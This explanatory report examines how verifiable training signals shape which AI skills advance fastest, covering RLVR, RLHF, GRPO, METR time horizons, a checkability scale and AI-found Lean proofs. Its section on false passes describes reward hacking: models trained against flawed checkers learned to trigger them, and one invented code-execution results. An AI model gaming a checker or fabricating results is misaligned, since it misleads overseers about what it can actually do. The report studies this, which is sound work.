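# Verifiability of training signals and which AI skills advance fastest

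## What a training signal is, and the argument to be tested

A training signal is the information that a training process uses to tell a good attempt from a bad one. For some skills the signal is cheap to obtain and exact, because a computer can run a piece of code and find out within seconds whether it works. For others, such as giving advice on how to conduct a negotiation, the signal comes late, is expensive to obtain or depends on who is judging. Several AI researchers think this difference largely determines which skills AI models acquire first. This matters for safety because finding flaws in software seems to have the first kind of signal, while helping rival governments reach a workable agreement seems to have the second.

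### How a model learns from a score

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which its developers set in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each word (or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text from the words before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true next word more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this stage as the source of the model's general knowledge and command of language. This training signal is plentiful because the correct next word is always known, but it measures resemblance to human writing. A pretrained model therefore learns roughly what people have written about bargaining and forecasting, and gets little push to do either better than the writers did. Developers usually then train the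 model on example answers written by people, which is expensive and still a form of imitation.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers repeat this loop many times, and because the model generates its own attempts, it can find methods that no person demonstrated.

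Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, and here it is a short program with two tests. The list 3, 1, 2 must give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 must give 2.5. The model writes eight versions. Five of them don't average the two middle numbers when the list has even length, so they fail the second test and get a reward of 0. The other three pass both tests and get a reward of 1. Training then makes the three successful versions more likely and moves on to the next problem. No person has to read any of the code. The literature calls this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

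An essay on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre has no such test. The usual substitute is approval training, known in the literature as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two essays on the same question and pick the better one, which they find easier than writing a perfect essay themselves. Their choices then train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The standard formula, which Liu and colleagues trace to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952, links the choice between essays A and B to a hidden score r for each:

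P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers fit the scores to people's choices, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards essays with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its earlier version, because a model trained hard on the scores learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

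Once a reward model exists, it can grade essays by the million, much as a test program grades code, but the two kinds of score mean different things. Passing the median tests is a fact about the function, whoever looks at it, while a high essay score is a guess about the opinions of raters, which Liu and colleagues describe as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next. Comparisons also reveal only differences between scores, so a reward model can learn that essay A beats essay B without learning whether either is any good.

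A function can pass both of the tests above and still crash on an empty list. A model trained against incomplete tests will learn to pass them, which doesn't ensure that its code is correct. Checkability is therefore a matter of degree. A task is more checkable when someone can establish success quickly, cheaply, reliably and many times over.

### From Christiano's essay to the statements of 2025

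The idea that AI will improve first at what people can measure is older than the training methods that made it prominent. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep those that work. Trial and error doesn't help with the second task, because no result comes back in time to learn from. Christiano drew the same contrast between other goals, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Easily measured goals already have an advantage in human institutions, and he expected machine learning to widen it by searching through far more strategies than people can.

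Christiano was concerned more with the direction of society than with when AI would acquire particular skills. He feared that human reasoning about what is worth wanting would slowly lose influence to the optimisation of proxies, the measures people use because the real goal is harder to observe. People would correct the proxies for a while, until doing so became too complicated for them.

Critics have disputed the claim that ease of measurement leads to power. In the exchange around *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a defender of Christiano's claim offered a modest version of it, which requires only that easily measured goals become easier to pursue than they were, not that competition becomes fiercer. A critic replied that this helps only organisations whose success depends on people watching metrics. An organisation that has to deal with reality gains nothing from staff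 whose beliefs are correct only in easily measured ways. The objection has force against the social prediction, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that training works better where measurement is easy.

By 2025 that narrower claim had become a rule of thumb among people who build AI. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposed that a task is as easy to train as it is to verify. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, named the same property as the best predictor of what AI will automate. He placed creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag, and added that such tasks have to rely on imitation or on generalisation from other training. Neither was writing about catastrophe, and Wei found the prospect exciting. The worry arises when one sorts skills by what they could do to the world and asks which kinds are easy to verify.

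### Dangerous skills and coordinating skills

A catastrophe-relevant skill is one that would let people or AI systems do very large harm. The most careful attempt at a list comes from Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Karnofsky looked for abilities that could plausibly lead to damage above $100 billion, or would be substantially likely to cause more than $10 billion, and that might appear fairly soon. Six met the test:

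- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a modestly funded state programme to field far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each person it sways
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of such a state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities
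- automating research on AI itself, or greatly accelerating it

Long unsupervised operation, in which an AI system gathers resources without people in the loop, belongs to the same family of concerns.

Coordination-relevant skills help people foresee dangers and reach and keep agreements. They include forecasting, negotiation, mediation, strategic advice and monitoring whether parties comply with their agreements.

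The order in which AI abilities arrive could matter because the safeguards are slow to build. Karnofsky's examples are models that reliably refuse dangerous requests, protection of a model's parameters against determined thieves, and ways to detect a system that seeks power against its developers' wishes. Some of these may need inventions that nobody has made yet. Deciding to prepare requires foresight, and getting competing companies or states to share the burden requires agreement. If AI models become dangerous before they become good at helping with both, the people in charge will have to prepare without that help and in less time.

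However, a dangerous skill that arrives early does not always lead to disaster. Karnofsky leaves fraud off the list because banks would respond to early incidents by using the same sort of AI to improve detection. The order in which skills arrive probably matters most where defences take years to build or require cooperation between parties who distrust one another. The size of the gap also matters, since a lead of several years could decide how well anyone was prepared, while a lead of a few months would be a nuisance.

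### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

To say that one group of skills is ahead, one needs a common measure of progress. The best known is the time horizon: the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed professionals on most of them. One task takes a person three seconds (pick the shell script from four file names), another nine minutes (fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation), and another eight hours (make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster). Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For a task that takes a person time t, the researchers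 fitted the model's chance of success with a curve equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With β equal to 1, a task twice as long as the horizon succeeds one time in three, and a task a quarter as long succeeds four times in five. That is close to what Kwa and colleagues found, since the lengths at which models succeeded 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than their time horizons.

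The horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over those years it doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months. It describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can run by itself, and models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

The rate at which time horizons grow is better established than any single estimate of a horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from real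 attempts by people. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

A more basic limit is that a program scored every task in the 2025 suite, so the well-known curve records progress only on checkable work. The curve alone cannot show that checkable skills are improving faster than others, because it does not include the others. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. This is only mild evidence against a widening gap, since a messy task with an automatic score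 is still checkable.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting dangerous skills to come first has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence would count against each.

1. *Reinforcement learning improves the skills whose attempts someone or something can score well.* A skill with excellent checks that stalled under heavy training would tell against this, and so would a skill without checks that advanced just as fast. Commercial demand is a rival explanation, because companies also train hardest on what they can sell. The early record was mixed. In August 2025 Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, especially on easily verified programming, with a horizon of eight hours by that date as one possible result. The horizon had in fact been doubling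 about every 135 days, perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

2. *Programs can score attempts at code, mathematics and exploit-finding automatically.* (An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend.) The premise weakens if automatic scores capture only part of the skill. There is some sign of that in coding, where METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially under holistic scoring, as compared with scoring by algorithm.

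3. *Nothing comparable scores forecasting, negotiation and strategic judgement.* This is too strong if one takes it literally, as a forecast does eventually turn out right or wrong. The defensible version is that the answer comes too late, too rarely or too ambiguously to train on at scale. A cheap substitute would refute it, provided that models trained on the substitute also did better when judged by real outcomes.

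4. *Gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks only in part.* The direct test is to train a model on checkable tasks alone and see how much its judgement improves. Comparisons of finished models are more common. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays one from November 2026: METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models had designed to be useful, and the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. That shows a gap on one date. To break or confirm the premise one would need to know whether the gap is closing.

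5. *So catastrophe-relevant skills will arrive before coordination-relevant ones.* Even if all four premises hold, this follows only if the dangerous skills are mostly checkable. Finding vulnerabilities fits well, and much of AI research probably does. A biological weapon, however, has to work outside a computer, and persuasion has to work on people. "Arrive" also hides a difference in thresholds: a forecasting assistant might be worth having while it is still mediocre, whereas a mediocre guide to weapons-making may do little harm. The conclusion would fail if measurements showed coordinating skills reaching a useful level before dangerous skills reached a harmful one, even while the dangerous skills improved faster.

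## How to score how checkable a skill is

Testing whether checkable skills advance first requires a way to tell how checkable a skill is. The usual starting point is two short lists of criteria, both by people who have trained AI models.

### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three conditions

The statement that Wei calls verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

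- agreed truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds
- scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time
- low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution
- graded reward: the check can rank solutions to a single problem instead of only passing or failing them

Wei's reason for the list is that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, so it learns most when it can make many of them and each carries a lot of information. Graded reward is the least necessary of the five. Most AI benchmarks mark an answer only right or wrong, but averaging those marks over many problems still gives a smooth measure of progress.

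Karpathy considers how far an AI can practise a task. He asks for an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (the AI can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Efficiency covers Wei's speed and scale, and resetting is Karpathy's addition. A programmer can restore the same broken program ten thousand times, but a mediator can't restart talks between two governments from the same point, because each remembers what the other offered. Karpathy's list omits noise, although an instant, automatic check can still give wrong results.

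### Checking compared with solving

Some tasks take far less work to check than to solve, which Wei calls asymmetry of verification. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

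Asymmetry is the ratio of the effort of solving a task to the effort of checking it, but training depends on the absolute effort each check takes. A computer adds 900-digit numbers in far less than a second, so a developer could easily train a model on such sums, though this would be of little use because the checking program already solves the task. Asymmetry matters more on problems that nobody has solved. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement, so AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and checks them, can search for better arrangements without anyone knowing the best one.

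People can also make a task more checkable by preparing for it. Marking a competition math problem is tedious from scratch but trivial with an answer key. Reading code to see whether it is correct is slow, but a good set of tests checks it in seconds. The preparation is done once and helps with every attempt, so a test suite that costs $5,000 to write adds half a cent per check if a developer uses it a million times. For some tasks, preparation helps only partly. Wei notes that a list of famous Dutch footballers would help in marking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but many answers would still need looking up.

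In Sequoia Capital's interview *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), Karpathy said that people can eventually make almost everything verifiable to some extent. He suggested that even writing might get a reasonable score from a council of language models. If he is right, a checkability score depends on today's checking tools as well as the task, and it will go out of date. Making a task checkable also builds someone's choices into the check. Keles, a blogger on verification whose work Wei recommends, points out that a machine tests only the facts that someone chose to state, and doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for one system.

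### A scale with cut-offs

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the closest thing to a published scale. It scores 17,951 tasks from O*NET, a database of US occupations, for how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. The 43.9% of tasks that need a physical body get zero. A language model rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. For verification, 1 means that only rare experts can judge the work and they disagree, and 10 means that a program can determine whether the work is correct. For simulation, 1 means that the task needs live markets or real people with something at stake, and 10 means that it already exists in software and is almost free to copy. A task's score is the average of its eight ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Data entry keyers scored highest of all occupations, at 76.

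Two other language models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, so the rubric gives stable answers. But the models could share the same mistakes, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have yet to compare their index with the automation employers have carried out. Averaging the eight ratings is another weakness, because a task rated 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification would score 87.5, well above data entry, even though a model would have almost no signal to train on. Such lopsided tasks are probably rare, since most of the ratings tend to rise and fall together, but they are the cases where a scale is most useful.

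The scale below combines Wei's and Karpathy's criteria, with separate rows for cost and delay. A task's overall score is its lowest row score, because one missing condition can stop training. The cut-offs are round numbers that nobody has validated.

| Property | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: how often independent experts reach the same verdict | over 99% | 90–99% | 70–90% | under 70% |
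| Delay before the answer is known | under a minute | a minute to a day | a day to a month | over a month |
| Cost per check, including staff and materials | under 1 cent | 1 cent to $1 | $1 to $100 | over $100 |
| Fresh starts: attempts that can begin at once from the same situation | over 10,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 2 to 99 | the situation occurs once |
| Reliability: 1 minus the rates of false passes and false failures | over 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 | under 0.3 |
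| Grading | degrees of credit | pass or fail; at least 1 attempt in 10 passes | pass or fail; at least 1 in 1,000 passes | fewer pass |

The cost cut-offs follow from the number of checks training needs. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 10,239 programming problems. The model attempted each problem eight times in each of two passes, requiring about 164,000 checks. Those checks would cost $1,640 at one cent each, $164,000 at a dollar each, and more than $16 million at $100 each.

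The grading row depends on the model as well as the task. In this kind of training, the algorithm compares attempts within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. A group of eight contains at least one success 57% of the time if one attempt in ten passes, but only 0.8% of the time if one in a thousand passes. As Rad and colleagues point out, training has nothing to amplify if the model never produces a right answer. Partial credit helps because it separates near misses from hopeless attempts.

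Sudoku scores 3 on every row, since a program can count how many rows, columns and boxes a grid has right. The bison diet gets 0 for both delay and cost. An essay on charging drivers to enter a city, graded by a language model, scores well on delay, cost and fresh starts but may still get 0 for agreement. The essay and the diet then have the same overall score for different reasons. Cheaper, faster trials would raise the diet's score but not the essay's, so the row that limits a task's score is worth recording beside it.

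### Checks per year

Differences in delay are far larger than they sound. The table uses illustrative times for three kinds of check and assumes that a single machine, laboratory bench or forecaster does one check at a time.

| Check | Time per check | Checks per year | Time for 164,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | 10 seconds | about 3.15 million | 19 days |
| Laboratory assay (a test of a sample) | 2 weeks | 26 | about 6,300 years |
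| Forecast | 90 days | 4 | about 40,000 years |

The first figure is the 31,536,000 seconds in a year divided by ten. The others are 52 weeks divided by two and 365 days divided by 90.

Developers would run these checks in parallel. A developer with a thousand machines could finish 164,000 software tests in under half an hour. A model can also forecast a thousand events at once and collect about 4,000 answers a year instead of four. It is much easier to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one with a thousand outcomes than with one.

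However, all thousand answers still arrive 90 days later. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and each round uses attempts by the model as adjusted in the previous round. Rad and colleagues' training took 1,410 rounds. With enough machines, the total wait over that many rounds would be about four hours for 10-second tests, 54 years for two-week assays, and nearly 350 years for 90-day forecasts. These figures aren't predictions, since developers could use fewer and larger rounds, but adding forecasts to each round doesn't shorten the wait between rounds.

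Staggering the questions doesn't solve the problem either. If the model makes new 90-day forecasts every day, answers arrive daily after the first 90 days, but each one scores a forecast made by a three-month-old version of the model. Forecasts over the same period also tend to succeed or fail together. An unexpected recession could spoil hundreds of economic forecasts at once, but the model would learn about only one recession. Questions about past events avoid the wait, but the model may already have read the answers.

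A fast check has another use, since a model can run it on its own work partway through a long task.

### What false passes and false failures do to training

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false pass rewards a wrong attempt, and a false failure gives nothing to a right one. Suppose that a model gets 20 of 100 attempts right, and that the checker passes 20% of wrong attempts and fails 10% of right ones. It then passes 18 of the 20 right attempts and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so nearly half of the rewards go to wrong answers. That sounds ruinous, but a right attempt still earns a reward 90% of the time and a wrong one only 20% of the time. On average, training pushes the model towards right answers. The difference between those two chances is a measure of how well the checker tells right from wrong:

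J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate

In this case, J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, the checker rewards wrong attempts more often than right ones.

Rad and colleagues tested these error rates and several others by flipping verdicts while training their model to write Python. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of unfamiliar problems on the first attempt.

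| False passes | False failures | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The checker from the worked case preserved nearly three quarters of the improvement. The model learned almost nothing from training when J was zero, and it lost the ability it already had when J was slightly negative.

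At the same J of 0.3, false passes did more damage than false failures. *Rate or Fate?* offers a reason. In its theory, the push towards right answers equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they vary. When most attempts are wrong, frequent false passes reward many wrong answers and make the rewards vary more, while false failures leave only a few rewards, all deserved. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a push about 2.3 times as strong with false failures alone as with false passes alone. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, when most attempts are right.

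The theory also implies that training with any checker whose J is positive reaches the same final ability, only more slowly. A J of 0.5 would require about twice as much training. The experiment was too short to confirm this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that random errors do lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version.

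Random errors are fairly harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems and reversed every verdict in randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, though the loss could have been more than four points given the uncertainty. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. Reversing verdicts on individual attempts did more harm, even at 10%. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model met a problem, so the errors could cancel out.

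Many real checkers make the same mistake every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) treats the false passes of real test suites as persistent errors tied to particular tasks, and these errors don't average out. If a model can learn to trigger such an error, training will teach it to.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Models trained with an accurate checker went from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then altered the checker so that it also passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it improved less than with the accurate checker because it earned full reward whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", the model began to write code-like text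 and make up the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi give the final scores as 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The outcome depended on whether the habit that earned the false pass accompanied good work, and on how often the model showed that habit before training. The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another version of the experiment, the checker accepted answers close to the true sum on either side. Egashira and colleagues then narrowed it to accept near misses on one side only. The narrower checker made fewer errors at first, yet training went worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

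False failures were much less dangerous, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and another fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both still improved at arithmetic. False passes were also harder to repair. Using an accurate checker in one round in ten largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed it in every other round.

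For these reasons, a checker whose false passes a model could learn to trigger should get no more than 1 for reliability, however high its J. The score also applies to a particular checker, not to a whole subject. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. On the same problems, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. Some language-model judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Formal proof can also produce false passes. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a faulty translation of the original problem.

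False passes distort both a model's progress and measurements of it. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which leaky tests inflated the reward during training by about 8 points, while accuracy on problems outside the training set changed by 0.2. Judged by the reward alone, the model seemed to be improving much faster than it was.

### Where a score misleads

The easiest mistake is to score a whole field by its most checkable part. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that even one task description can be too broad for a single score. "Prepare reports" is easy to train for when a statistical assistant formats tables of numbers, and hard when a chief sustainability officer weighs qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties.

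Wei observes that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works. A few minutes of clicking will show that pages load and photographs appear, but not whether the site can withstand an attack or a sudden rush of millions of users. Engineers spend a large part of those years on security and capacity, so "building a website" should be split into several tasks with separate scores.

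Verifier's law is also not a measurement. Wei says that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability but gives neither quantity a unit. The evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. Wei adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence considerably because it leaves few such benchmarks for AI to fail on. The law predicts that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and "possible to solve", so a defender could explain away almost any failure by calling the task impossible. A copy of the passage on Wei's blog has the heading "Verifier's rule", which suits it better.

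There is a little evidence that training gains are roughly proportional to one ingredient of verifiability. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a perfect checker raised the share of problems solved by 8.0 points. If the gain were proportional, a checker with a J of 0.7 would add 5.6 points, and it added 5.8. A J of 0.3 would add 2.4, and the two runs at that level added 3.2 and 1.8. However, the experiment used one small model, a fixed amount of training and random errors, and Egashira and colleagues' results show that the pattern fails once a model can learn to trigger the errors. The wider evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Other things being equal, a skill that scores 3 should advance sooner than one that scores 1, but there is no evidence yet that it will advance three times as fast.

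## Code, mathematics and finding software flaws: skills a machine can check

Code, competition mathematics and the search for software flaws score near the top of the verifiability scale, because a program can decide within seconds or minutes whether an attempt succeeded. If checkable skills advance fastest, these three should be among the fastest to advance. Developers can train all three with the same loop, changing only the verifier.

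### One round of training

Much of the published work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek's later R1 model with popularizing the training loop by pairing GRPO with a program that marks answers right or wrong.

Suppose the question is what the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100 add up to. The model answers it four times, and the answers differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The verifier finds the final number in each answer, compares it with the stored solution, 735, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

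A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

The result, A, is the answer's advantage. One right answer in four makes the average 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 735 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 637 (leaves out 98) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 840 (includes 105) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
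| 721 (divides 5,050 by 7 and rounds) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The last step is the update, which makes the words of the first answer more probable and the words of the other three less so. For each word, let ρ be its probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

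The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one lucky answer can change the model. With ε at 0.2, if a word in the right answer had a 50% chance, the model gets credit for raising that chance to 60% but none for raising it further. D is the usual penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, and β sets its weight (DeepSeek used 0.04). Training then continues on new questions with the slightly changed model.

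Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model, to predict an answer's expected score. DeepSeek's researchers used the group average instead, which saves memory and computing. Comparing each answer with the group average also directs training towards questions at the edge of the model's ability. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns equally little from easy and impossible questions. If three are right, each of them gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

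When correct answers are rare, each one gets a large training update. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, and a single correct answer among 64 has an advantage of 7.9. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a correct answer. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains a correct answer about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%.

Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless or mistaken step in a right answer becomes more likely along with the good ones. Only repetition over many groups of answers separates the good steps from the bad. The reward carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may run to thousands of words, and the training loop gets no other information about correctness. This is an inefficient way to learn, which is why it matters so much that checks take little compute.

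### What the verifier checks in each field

For code, the verifier usually runs the program against unit tests like the two for the median function, but some developers score code without running it. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of the field, describes SWE-RL, which trained a model to repair software by comparing its repairs with the ones programmers had made. The model fixed 41.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. Training this way needs no working test environment, but a correct repair can score badly if it differs from the programmer's.

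Mathematics has two verifiers. The simpler one compares the final answer with an answer key, as in the sum above. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reaches 735 through two errors that cancel gets full reward. Answer matching also doesn't work for proofs, because the reasoning is what needs checking.

In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as computer code, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. To train a model on this, a developer fixes the statement of a theorem, lets the model attempt a proof, and rewards it if the kernel accepts. Persuasive writing can't get an invalid proof accepted, and the check is equally strict however long the proof or obscure its ideas.

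The weak point is the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and all four are natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean processes this statement without an error, though no proof of it can pass. An error that makes a theorem easier than the original is worse for training, because a model can then be rewarded for proving something trivial.

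Checking whether a model has found a software flaw requires a program, an isolated computer to run it on, and a way to detect that the program has broken. In one common kind of test, the model must supply an input that crashes the program, and a monitor records the crash. Testers can confirm that the model found the intended flaw by running the same input on a repaired copy, which should not crash. In another kind, testers protect a secret string, and the model succeeds if it reports the string. The results are quick and undisputed, and testers can reset the machine as often as needed.

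These checks work much better for discovering new vulnerabilities than for strengthening a state's cyber operations, both among Karnofsky's dangerous skills. An operation against a defended organisation has to go unnoticed for a long time while its defenders change their behaviour, and a sealed test measures little of that. A full operation would probably score 1 or 2 on the scale, while finding a crash scores 3.

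### Mathematics in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof took the form of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics). They asked four things about it:

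- whether the statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted as part of Mathlib
- whether the code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed
- whether the code proves that exact statement, which two independent tools confirmed
- whether the proof is valid, which several checkers in different programming languages confirmed

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. This matters because Lean's logic is implemented in software, which has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through.

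*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems, which include the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

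People trusted the proof long before they understood it. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen unproved assumptions and relied on the Lean code for the rest. Mathematicians normally come to trust a proof by understanding it. Lean can check a proof before anyone understands it, and training needs only the result of that check.

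On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported solutions or progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which a machine can check. The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code, because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

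Even a paper with Lean code may have only part of its contents checked. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI presented the code only as an accompaniment. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, from early December, was also only partly checked. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem, that there is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many such spaces.

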